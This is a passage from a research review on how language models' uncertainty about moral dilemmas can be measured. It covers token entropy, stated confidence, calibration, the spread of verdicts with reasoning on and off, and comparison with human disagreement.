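Hₜ = −Σᵥ P(v | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁) log P(v | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁)

where v runs over the model's whole vocabulary. The total mostly reflects choices of wording, but the way the entropy changes along the trace may still be informative.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* tested this idea on school arithmetic and logic puzzles with five models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used the entropy and two other measures of uncertainty, each applied to both the next token and the eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. For each curve, the researchers recorded the average over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope, and how closely the curve followed a straight line. They trained a simple classifier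 on these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was correct.

On the arithmetic problems, the classifier scored a correct trace higher than an incorrect one up to 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the two models trained to write long reasoning, the figures were 78.6 and 72.7 per cent. With only the first 300 tokens, the classifier reached 80.1 per cent in the best case. Results on the logic puzzles were less consistent, and close to chance for some models.

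Correct traces showed a steeper and less even fall in uncertainty. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found something similar on problems that models usually get wrong. Compared with incorrect attempts at the same problem, correct ones started with lower confidence and gained confidence towards the end. Early doubt may therefore be a good sign on hard problems, so high entropy at the start of a trace isn't necessarily a defect.

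The classifier can't transfer directly to moral questions, because training it requires correct and incorrect answers. One could instead train it to predict, for example, whether 20 repeated traces on the same dilemma agree. If it succeeded on new dilemmas, the entropy along a single trace would provide an estimate of disagreement between traces with less compute than generating repeated traces. Simpler measures may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the average entropy of early answer proposals and the entropy of the last one.

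### What closed models leave out

Researchers can use only the signals that a model's provider makes available. OpenAI's o3-mini gives no reasoning trace, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva could measure how often its verdicts changed but not how often it re-checked them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries of its reasoning to Davidson. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading closed reasoning models generally don't provide the scores needed to compute token probabilities, which rules out measuring token entropy.

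Counts of hedges or re-checks are unreliable when taken from a summary of the reasoning. The program that writes the summary may condense five reconsiderations into one sentence or rewrite a hesitant passage as a confident one, and a change in the summariser could be mistaken for a change in the model. Summaries can still show which considerations came up. Gemini's mentioned replies and like counts more often when both posts contained the same slur, as one would expect if the model had to look beyond the offensive language. Davidson also obtained token counts from all three closed models he tested, so trace length can be measured even when the full text is unavailable.

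### Asking the model how confident it is

Stated confidence requires no access to the trace, since a user can ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "almost certain". Interpreting the number is harder. On a factual question, it is meant to be the probability that the answer is correct, but on a contested dilemma it might represent the model's credence in its verdict, a prediction that other people would agree, or a willingness to defend the verdict.

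A model's stated confidence can be uninformative on moral questions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers from a non-reasoning model to variants of a trolley problem. In one of the two sets of prompts, every confidence rating was 8 or 9 out of 10. All 31 answers included a rating, but several never chose an action, so it is unclear what their ratings applied to.

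The evidence on reasoning models' stated confidence comes from factual questions, and two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models typically stated confidence above 85 per cent, even when they were wrong. Mei and colleagues also ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and concluded that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

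The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across all the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 per cent and calibration error fell by 5.5 per cent. Calibration worsened where extra reasoning hardly improved the answers. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, accuracy rose a little and calibration error rose much more.

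The researchers also looked separately at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Because none of these answers were correct, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, which rose between low and high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. More reasoning therefore made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

Yoon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same base models. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure they used. On trivia questions, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The non-reasoning model put more than 80 per cent of its answers in the top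 two confidence bands, while the reasoning model spread its ratings more widely.

They traced the gain to passages where the models explored alternatives and backtracked. When they cut these passages and kept only the steps that supported the final answer, the calibration error on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning. Removing the hedges had a much smaller effect. Calibration also improved steadily over the course of the reasoning models' traces, which didn't happen in the non-reasoning models.

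Both results can be true, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than a model that doesn't reason at length and still become overconfident when it reasons for longer than it needs to. Yoon and colleagues found signs of this. Adding "Wait" at the end of a trace to force more reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration, and the reasoning models still seldom gave a confidence below 55 per cent.

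Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger reasoning budgets. They gave models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked them to guess whether the scientists had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially when it was low or medium. The task doesn't measure a model's confidence in its own answer, but it resembles a contested dilemma in that the right response is sometimes that the matter is unsettled.

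Contested dilemmas look most like the questions on which extra reasoning failed to improve accuracy. In mathematics, higher confidence after long reasoning is often appropriate because the answer is more likely to be right. The doctor's question has no agreed answer, so longer reasoning may not bring the gain in accuracy that offset the rise in confidence on GPQA. But this is an argument by analogy, and none of these studies included a moral question.

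Having a model review its trace gives equally mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before giving a new confidence rating. This improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90 and 95 per cent nearly doubled.

### What a stated number measures

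A more recent study doubts that stated confidence is mainly an estimate of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer factual questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". He measured how well the rating predicted each outcome, using the ranking score from before (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and took the difference:

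gap = score for predicting the decision to commit − score for predicting a correct answer

The median gap was 0.13 for ratings in words from four non-reasoning models and about 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities. The ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with scores between 0.53 and 0.65, but they were considerably better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Kumaran reports the same pattern in four reasoning models.

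On moral questions, training can affect how readily a model commits to a verdict, separately from any moral doubt. A model trained to be careful about abortion might state low confidence and still give the same verdict in every trace. Another might state high confidence in a verdict that it reverses in half of its traces.

Irrelevant context can also change a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut the last 64 tokens from reasoning traces and asked a model how confident it was in the partial solution. For the same text, stated confidence was lower on average when the question stood alone than when it appeared in other contexts. The frequency of re-checking also changed with context, so both signals depend partly on what else is in the prompt.

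Newer work tries to train models to state their confidence more accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that models start out stating confidence within a narrow range, so reinforcement learning rarely tries other values. Training them first on confidence levels derived from their own repeated attempts improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *CALIBER* (2026) asks models for their confidence before reasoning, as an estimate of whether they can solve the question, and again afterwards, as an estimate of whether their particular answer is correct.

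Neither method applies unchanged to dilemmas without an answer key, but researchers can still test one kind of stated confidence. After each trace, they could ask the model how likely it would be to reach the same verdict if it started again, and compare the reply with its verdicts over repeated traces. In the doctor example, a well-calibrated model would answer about 65 per cent after a trace that ended in "permissible" and about 35 per cent after one that ended in "impermissible". If it answered 95 per cent both times, its stated confidence would have saturated along with its final-answer probability.

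## Whether reasoning widens or narrows the spread of verdicts

Reasoning could bring a model's verdicts on a contested dilemma closer together, since a longer trace is more likely to cover every important consideration. It could also spread them out, because chance differences in early wording have more steps in which to change the conclusion. Researchers have found both effects, partly because they measured different things. Verdicts can vary between repeated traces of one model or between models. A single answer can also leave the matter open, for example by splitting the blame between two people or recommending a coin toss.

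Different combinations of these spreads can add up to the same total. Suppose two models answer the doctor's question many times, and the doctor gets a reply from one of them at random. In every row below, the doctor has a 50 per cent chance of being advised to speak, so the total entropy is 1 bit.

| How the two models answer | Inside answers | Between traces | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
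| Every answer tells the doctor to toss a coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Each model says "speak" in half of its traces and "keep silent" in the other half | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| One model always says "speak" and the other always says "keep silent" | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In general, let r be the probability that one answer gives to speaking (1, 0, or 0.5 for a coin toss), p the average of r over one model's traces, and p̄ the average of p over models. Then

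H(p̄) = E[H(r)] + (E[H(p)] − E[H(r)]) + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)])

where E is an average over traces and models. From left to right, the terms measure the spread inside answers, between traces and between models. None can be negative, because the entropy curve bends downwards. Reasoning can lower one term and raise another, so a study that measures only one of them can't show whether the total went up or down.

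### Five models with reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, by the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur, makes the most direct comparison between models. Madur tested each of five models with reasoning off and on, changing nothing else. (Gemini 3 Flash has no off setting, so Madur compared minimal with low reasoning.) The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each required a yes-or-no verdict, and Madur took the majority of three samples, too few to measure the spread between traces.

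To measure agreement between the models, Madur used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Over all the scenarios, the score was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with reasoning, so reasoning made almost no difference overall.

Madur then sorted the scenarios by the verdicts the models gave without reasoning. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios and split on the other 21. The table also gives the average number of model pairs, out of ten, that agreed. The pair counts for all scenarios, and for those 79 with reasoning, are derived from Madur's other figures.

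| Scenarios | α without reasoning | α with reasoning | Agreeing pairs without reasoning | Agreeing pairs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 21 disputed | 0.08 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 79 consensus | 1.00 | 0.95 | 10 | 9.8 |

On the disputed scenarios, agreement rose in ten cases, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. The 95 per cent interval for the change in α runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. A test on the pair counts gave p = 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons and acknowledges that the result would not be significant after correcting for that many. This is only weak evidence that reasoning narrows disagreement between models.

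The models were also less divided on the disputed scenarios than an α of 0.08 suggests. A 4–1 split leaves six agreeing pairs and a 3–2 split leaves four, so an average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter. On the footbridge dilemma, for example, only Gemini approved of pushing the stranger.

### Sorting by disagreement changes the result

Agreement in the consensus group could only fall, because it started at the maximum. The rise in the disputed group is also suspect, because of regression to the mean. If verdicts are partly random, sorting scenarios by one set of verdicts puts some of them in the disputed group by chance, and a second set will show more agreement even if nothing has changed.

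Selecting scenarios by how much models initially agree can produce a large change in agreement on a second run, even when reasoning has no effect. Suppose five models each independently return "permissible" with probability 0.9, whether or not they reason. At least one model will dissent on 41 per cent of scenarios, and in those scenarios an average of 5.6 of the ten pairs of models will agree. If all five models judge those scenarios again, the expected number of agreeing pairs rises to 8.2. For scenarios that were initially unanimous, it falls from 10 to 8.2.

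It is hard to know how much of this happened in Madur's data. Verdicts varied across the three samples on only 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, which suggests little random noise. But three of the five models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses variation between samples. A verdict can also depend on incidental details of wording, and repeated sampling doesn't reveal that.

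Turning reasoning on changed 25 of about 500 verdicts, or 5 per cent, which is about as often as paraphrasing a scenario did. The rate was 1 per cent each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Ten of the scenarios came in two equivalent wordings, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of paraphrasing. The verdict changed with the wording in 2 of 50 comparisons without reasoning and in 4 of 50 with it.

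Of these changes, 21 were on disputed scenarios, since any change on a consensus scenario breaks its unanimity and only four consensus scenarios lost theirs. If those 21 had been random, the average number of agreeing pairs would have dropped slightly, to about 5.2. It rose to 6.7 because the changes tended to bring dissenting verdicts into line with the majority. Reasoning may have corrected idiosyncratic verdicts, or the lone dissents may have been flukes that any change in the prompt would have removed.

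We can avoid the sorting problem by counting pairs over all the scenarios. The disputed group gained 26 agreeing pairs and the consensus group lost 16, a net gain of 10 out of 1,000. If reasoning does make these models agree more, the effect is tiny.

The 80-fold difference in average trace length between the models also complicates the comparison, though length alone doesn't explain which verdicts changed. GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with an average of 84 reasoning tokens, while Gemini changed one with 532. Claude's stability is not evidence about long chains of thought, because its traces averaged only a sentence or two.

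### Choosing to decide at random

A yes-or-no verdict cannot show spread within a single answer. Hosseini and colleagues asked seven models, with thinking on and off, to give scarce medical treatment to one of two patients or to decide at random. The models chose to randomise in 88.0 per cent of cases with thinking on and 81.5 per cent with it off.

Two models account for nearly all of this difference. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of choosing the patient without a harmful habit fell from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9 to 46.1 per cent. The other five chose that patient at most 5 per cent of the time in either mode, so their rates could not have fallen by much. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini randomised every time they stopped choosing that patient, they would contribute 6.3 of the 6.5 points.

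DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how two spreads can move in opposite directions. The calculation below assumes that the model chose to randomise whenever it didn't choose the patient who lacked the habit.

| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers | 0.91 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Entropy of which patient gets the treatment | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Part of the patient entropy inside answers | 0.67 bits | 0.98 bits |
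| Part of the patient entropy between answers | 0.25 bits | 0.02 bits |

Someone who compared only the answers would conclude that thinking had made the model much more certain. But the answer it settled on leaves the choice of patient entirely to chance. (The figures pool several versions of the case, so the part between answers includes differences between versions as well as between traces.)

Hosseini and colleagues interpret randomising as a commitment to equal treatment rather than a sign of indecision, and there is some good evidence for this. In a related set of cases, thinking made most models assign the patient more responsibility for the illness and for missing out on treatment. If the models randomised because the two claims seemed balanced, more blame should have led to less randomising.

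The researchers also examined the reasoning behind 279 answers in which a model rated the patient highly responsible but still randomised. In 97 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. A keyword classifier, which the researchers call coarse, labelled the reasoning. The two GPT models supplied written explanations rather than reasoning traces.

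A test of the option's wording gave a less clear result. Five models chose the third option 79.3 per cent of the time when it read "decide randomly" and 59.1 per cent when it read "decline to choose". The drop suggests that many of the "decide randomly" answers expressed support for a fair lottery. But the models still declined to choose in most cases, which a firm believer in lotteries would have no obvious reason to do.

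Turning thinking on or off also had a smaller effect than changing whether the questions shared a conversation. In the main experiment, a model answered questions about several cases in one session and randomised 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation, the figure fell to 64 per cent. That drop is nearly three times the difference between thinking on and off.

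### More effort when people agree on the answer

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of switching between traces. Its test, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts about a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The models answered each prompt four times at each level of reasoning effort.

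The table compares the lowest and highest settings for each model. A model switched on a prompt if its four answers included both choices.

| Model | Answers that put the person or animal first, lowest effort | Same, highest effort | Prompts with a switch, lowest effort | Same, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 2.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 7.2% | 35.1% | 10.2% |
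| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% | 6.0% | 37.5% | 18.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 5.3% | 35.1% | 15.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% | 5.1% | 75.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 11.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8% | 27.5% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32.0% | 18.1% | 70.2% | 38.6% |

Six of the eight models switched on far fewer prompts at the highest reasoning setting, but Li and colleagues conclude that no dose response holds across models. MiniMax's low setting gave almost the same results as no reasoning, DeepSeek made nearly all of its improvement at its lowest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed.

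GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed a great deal with reasoning, but its rate of switching between traces stayed the same. Without reasoning, it put the person or animal first in every answer with a clear choice on 27 per cent of prompts. At maximum effort there were no such prompts, and it chose the person or animal only a few times, always on prompts where it chose the object in other answers. Measuring only the rate of switching can therefore miss a large change in what the model decides.

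All four human raters chose the object on every prompt, so these are not contested dilemmas. The models had a widely accepted answer to converge on, as in mathematics, and the drop in switching may only mean that reasoning made them better at finding it. The doctor's question may have no such answer for the traces to converge on.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in a smaller experiment, which used eight scenes on which models often put the person or animal first. Each model assessed the two risks separately before choosing. When Qwen3.5-27B had ranked the risks correctly, it still put the person or animal first 57.8 per cent of the time with reasoning and 22.6 per cent without. Over the full set of prompts, reasoning had reduced that choice from 46.8 to 27.5 per cent. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the scene, the earlier questions about risk, or both.

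An experiment on reasoning traces suggests how both results could arise. Li and colleagues took existing traces from four models and inserted, at a fixed point, a sentence saying that protecting people or animals should come before protecting property. This made the models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to put the person or animal first than inserting a neutral sentence did. A reminder of the physical facts shifted the choice by at most about 5 points in the other direction.

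If a general rule has that much influence, the spread between traces will depend on how often the model states it. Verdicts will be more uniform if the rule appears in every trace than if it appears in only half of them. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances both to state the rule and to reconsider it, so there is no reason to expect the spread to move in the same direction on every dilemma.

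### Explaining before judging

Models can give different kinds of verdicts when they write even a short explanation first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally had their four non-reasoning models judge a Reddit conflict and then explain the verdict. When the models explained first, the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one rose from 15.2 to 20.5 per cent, and the share that blamed only one party fell from 71.0 to 67.2 per cent. The size of the shift is uncertain because the published shares omit 12 to 14 per cent of verdicts.

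On unedited posts, explaining first changed 22.8 per cent of individual verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which adds no reasoning, changed 22.5 per cent, so the first figure does not show a strong effect of reasoning. But moving the instructions raised the share of verdicts blaming only one party to 78.8 per cent, while explaining first lowered it. Explaining first may therefore encourage models to share the blame between parties.

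Reasoning models changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts between prompt formats, while non-reasoning models changed 22 to 28 per cent between pairs of formats that asked for a fixed set of verdicts. This does not clearly show that reasoning models are more stable, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not run them with reasoning turned off, and most of the posts those models judged had been edited, while the figures for the non-reasoning models come from unedited posts.

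Claude provides the closest comparison between a model with and without extended thinking. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 13 per cent of its verdicts when it explained its reasoning before giving them, and 11 per cent when the instructions were moved. With extended thinking, Claude changed 18.3 per cent of its verdicts between formats. The two tests used different posts, which could explain the gap, but the results are not evidence that reasoning makes verdicts less sensitive to format.

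### Thinking past the natural stopping point

On math problems, longer thinking can widen the spread of a model's answers. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) reports experiments that used prompts such as "Wait" to keep a model reasoning. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the entropy of the answers increased. The paper attributes both the rise and the fall to the wider spread, which at first made the model more likely to reach the correct answer and later made it less likely.

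This is consistent with the fall in switching on ProtectionBench. A higher effort setting lets a model reason for longer and stop on its own, whereas "Wait" makes it continue after it has reached a conclusion, and each extra round could change that conclusion. A contested dilemma always has a good argument for the other side, so forced reconsideration could well scatter verdicts even more than it does in mathematics, but these experiments did not test that.

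It also doesn't contradict the proof that the entropy of the continuations must fall on average as a trace unfolds. That proof applies to earlier and later points in the same process. Turning reasoning on, raising the effort or adding "Wait" creates a different process, which may start with more or less entropy. In the doctor example, reasoning lowered the entropy slightly, but it could just as easily have raised it.

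### A design that separates the three spreads

So far, reasoning has reduced disagreement between traces mainly on questions where people agree on the answer. It has brought different models only slightly closer together, and the apparent gain in agreement on disputed cases may come from how the scenarios were sorted. It has moved some models towards lotteries. None of these studies compared one model's traces on contested dilemmas with reasoning on and off, using enough samples to tell whether reasoning changes how much they disagree.

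A better study would choose its contested dilemmas before looking at the models' verdicts, for example by picking ones people disagree about. It would give each dilemma to several models at several effort settings, in at least two wordings, and draw repeated traces at the same temperature. It would also run the no-reasoning condition twice, with a different wording each time. If agreement on the contested dilemmas rose as much between those two runs as it did when reasoning was on, the rise could not be credited to reasoning.

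Researchers could then compare pairs of verdicts. Suppose model A says "permissible" with probability a and model B with probability b. Two traces from A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two from B with probability 2b(1 − b), and one from each with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½[2a(1 − a) + 2b(1 − b)] + (a − b)²

The term in square brackets is the variation within each model, and (a − b)² is the disagreement between the models. If 65 per cent of A's traces and 35 per cent of B's give the verdict "permissible", for instance, a trace from A and a trace from B will differ 54.5 per cent of the time. Of this, 45.5 points come from variation within the models and only 9 from the difference between them. Majority votes would show one model for and one against, and hide the variation in each model's verdicts.

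Pair counts also keep the study affordable because they need few traces per dilemma. Four traces for each combination of 200 dilemmas, five models, two wordings and two settings would take 16,000 calls. Madur paid about $30 for 3,000 calls. At that rate, the study would cost about $160, or several times that with long traces.

To measure the spread within answers, the researchers would need to pose each dilemma in two forms. The first would force a choice between two verdicts, and the second would also allow shared blame, a lottery or a refusal to choose. They should offer the lottery and the refusal as separate options, since a model may favour only one. If reasoning made a model choose the lottery more often while its forced choices remained evenly split, its answers would look more uniform in the second form, but the first form would show that it still favoured neither side.

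## Comparing a model's spread with human disagreement

Researchers usually tell which dilemmas are contested by asking people to judge them. A dilemma that splits people 55 to 45 is more contested than one that splits them 95 to 5. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so human disagreement is also the nearest thing to an outside check on a model's uncertainty. Several studies have compared how widely models and people spread their verdicts on the same cases.

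### An undecided person and a divided population

One person's uncertainty and a population's division are different quantities. Suppose a hundred doctors are asked whether it is permissible to break a patient's confidence. If 65 are certain that it is and 35 are certain that it isn't, their verdicts have an entropy of 0.93 bits, although no doctor has any doubt. If every doctor instead has a credence of 0.65 that it is permissible and reports the likelier verdict, the verdicts have zero entropy, although each doctor has 0.93 bits of uncertainty. Using the entropy of the verdicts to measure individual uncertainty would therefore overestimate it in the first group and underestimate it in the second.

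Interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) show both kinds of spread. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live ten more years and a patient with no dependents who would live twenty. The participant called the choice really difficult, admitted to being indecisive, and then decided based on how long each patient would live. The recorded choice doesn't show that hesitation. Other participants decided by adding up points for each patient, so people can also disagree because they follow different rules.

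A model with good judgment therefore doesn't have to match the population. People may be divided because many haven't thought about the question, and they may all agree on something false. If the model has found a good argument that the 65 doctors are right, it should be more than 65 per cent confident.

But this defence only works for one dilemma at a time. When people who know the relevant facts reach opposite verdicts, that is some evidence that the question is hard, and a good judge would take it into account. To be justified in being as certain about hundreds of divisive dilemmas as about hundreds of easy ones, a model would have to have settled nearly all the divisive ones. More likely, the measure of its certainty is failing to detect doubt, especially if that measure is the probability of the final answer after long reasoning.

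So the fair test is whether a model's uncertainty rises where people are more divided, even if the amounts differ. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use one metric for each version of the comparison. Write p for the share of people who give a certain answer and p̂ for the model's figure:

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across cases

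distributional gap = average of |p − p̂| across cases

Suppose people split 50/50, 70/30 and 95/5 on three dilemmas, and a model splits 80/20, 90/10 and 99/1. The variance correlation is 0.96 because the model's spread rises and falls with the human spread. The distributional gap is 0.18 because the model's split is more lopsided than the human split on every dilemma. The objection applies much more to the gap than to the correlation. Unfortunately, most of the moral studies report something like the gap.

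### Coin flips and kidneys

People can express indecision directly if a survey includes that option. In a pilot for *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 people answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and could choose to flip a coin instead. They chose the coin in 275 of 930 votes, or 30 per cent. Another 60 people had to pick a patient, and the less popular patients got 149 of their 900 votes, or 17 per cent.

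If people who wanted a coin flip chose at random when forced to pick, the less popular patient would have received about 23 per cent of the votes in the second group. The actual figure suggests that they chose the more popular patient about 70 per cent of the time, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. People who ask for a coin flip can still lean towards one patient, so we shouldn't expect their forced verdicts to split evenly, and perhaps we shouldn't expect a model's to either.

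*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave a set of language models 14 scenarios from that research, 60 times each at temperature 1. Among people, 17.3 per cent of answers differed from the most common choice. Among models, the share that differed from the model's own most common choice ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of the two reasoning models with reported figures, DeepSeek R1 was at 4.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.6 per cent.

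R1's answers were more spread out than those of DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, whose spread was 0.8 per cent. R1 was unanimous on ten of the 14 scenarios. Its two widest splits were both on trade-offs between two attributes. The widest, 65 to 35, was between an 18-year-old with no dependents and a 32-year-old with two. This comparison covers only one pair of models and 14 scenarios, but in it the reasoning model's answers varied more, and did so on scenarios where variation is sensible.

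When the researchers added a coin flip as a third option, the models rarely chose it. R1 never chose it in the runs at temperatures 0 and 2. Wording the third option differently, such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. But these models are old, and the result may not hold for others. The newer models that Hosseini and colleagues tested usually chose to randomise.

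The researchers also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The models began to choose the coin flip, but over 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. A model can therefore flip the coin nearly as often as people do without flipping it in the same cases. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because individual choices may be hard to predict. The best fine-tuned model predicted 65.8 per cent of them correctly, and a small neural network trained only on this task predicted 66.6 per cent.

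The researchers answer the objection about populations by saying that they don't treat a model as a population. They think it matters whether a model's answers cover the range of views people hold, because a single deployed system may advise thousands of people. That is a good reason to care about the spread of advice, but it doesn't show that a model with less spread than the public is overconfident, because overconfidence concerns the model's own uncertainty.

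### Fit to human judgments as consensus falls

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. They had another model rewrite each post and kept only the rewrites that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. Each dilemma had 32 human judgments on average, sorted into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and every model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The score, called the distributional gap, is the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share.

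The gap grew as human consensus fell. Where people were almost evenly split, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for a panel that pooled several models' answers. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable".

Much of this growth results from how the score is defined. The table shows the gap for two hypothetical models, one that always gives the human majority verdict and one that always splits its verdicts evenly. Each gap is calculated at the midpoint of the consensus range.

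| Share of people who agree with the majority | Gap if the model always gives the majority verdict | Gap if the model always splits 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranges contain nearly equal numbers of dilemmas, so both imaginary models would average about 0.25. GPT-4o-mini scored the same, while the early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored 0.23 and 0.24. The average therefore can't show whether reasoning changed the spread, since a model with no spread and one with the maximum spread get the same result.

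The result for the most divisive dilemmas is more informative. A model that always gave the same verdict on each of these dilemmas would have a gap of about 0.45 or more, so the verdicts of OpenAI's models, with a gap of 0.34, must have varied somewhat. On a dilemma that divides people evenly, a gap of 0.34 means the model's verdicts split 84 to 16, which is an entropy of 0.63 bits. The average could also come from a mixture of dilemmas where the model's verdicts were unanimous and dilemmas where they were evenly split. We would need the entropy of the models' verdicts in each range to find out whether their uncertainty rises with human disagreement, and the gap doesn't give this.

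Russo and colleagues then gave the models sets of values sampled from human explanations and asked them to judge each dilemma with those values in mind. In the least settled cases, the gap fell from 31 percentage points for the panel to 5. This is suspiciously small, because with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model whose true probability equalled the human share would miss by about 7 points on average near an even split. In any case, a model told to adopt different values will give different verdicts. This may be useful for showing users a range of views, but we learn little from it about how uncertain the model was before the instruction.

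The human data has weaknesses too. The judges chose to comment on one forum, where they can read earlier replies before adding their own. Their split gives a rough idea of which dilemmas are divisive, but it isn't reliable enough to expect a model to match it to within a few points.

### Predicting disagreement among annotators

Ni and colleagues asked models to predict human disagreement rather than give their own verdicts. They used three tasks: deciding whether a social media post is hate speech, classifying the emotion in a post, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies. They split the emotion task into positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, which made five datasets in total.

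They compared three kinds of reasoning. Conventionally trained chat models answered either at once or after a short chain of thought, and models from the DeepSeek R1 family, trained for long reasoning, produced their usual traces. They obtained a distribution either by asking the model what percentage of annotators would apply a label, or by asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. They also used five model sizes and prompts with or without worked examples, which gave 60 set-ups in total.

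The clearest result about reasoning came from a subset of 200 cases per dataset on which between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. In 50 matched comparisons where the models had to give a percentage, the R1 models beat the conventional ones only 18 per cent of the time. For the conventional models, a short chain of thought beat answering at once 70 per cent of the time. The table gives the average distributional gap on these cases without worked examples in the prompt; a smaller gap is better.

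| Dataset | Chat models, no reasoning | Chat models, short chain of thought | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The R1 models did worse than the chat models with a short chain of thought on every dataset, but better than the chat models without reasoning on four of the five. With worked examples in the prompt, the R1 models had the largest average gap on every dataset except hate speech. The evidence that long reasoning does harm is therefore strongest when it is compared with short reasoning. All three groups did poorly in absolute terms. Always answering 50 per cent would have missed by at most 17 points on any of these cases, although the models had no information indicating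 that all the cases were divisive.

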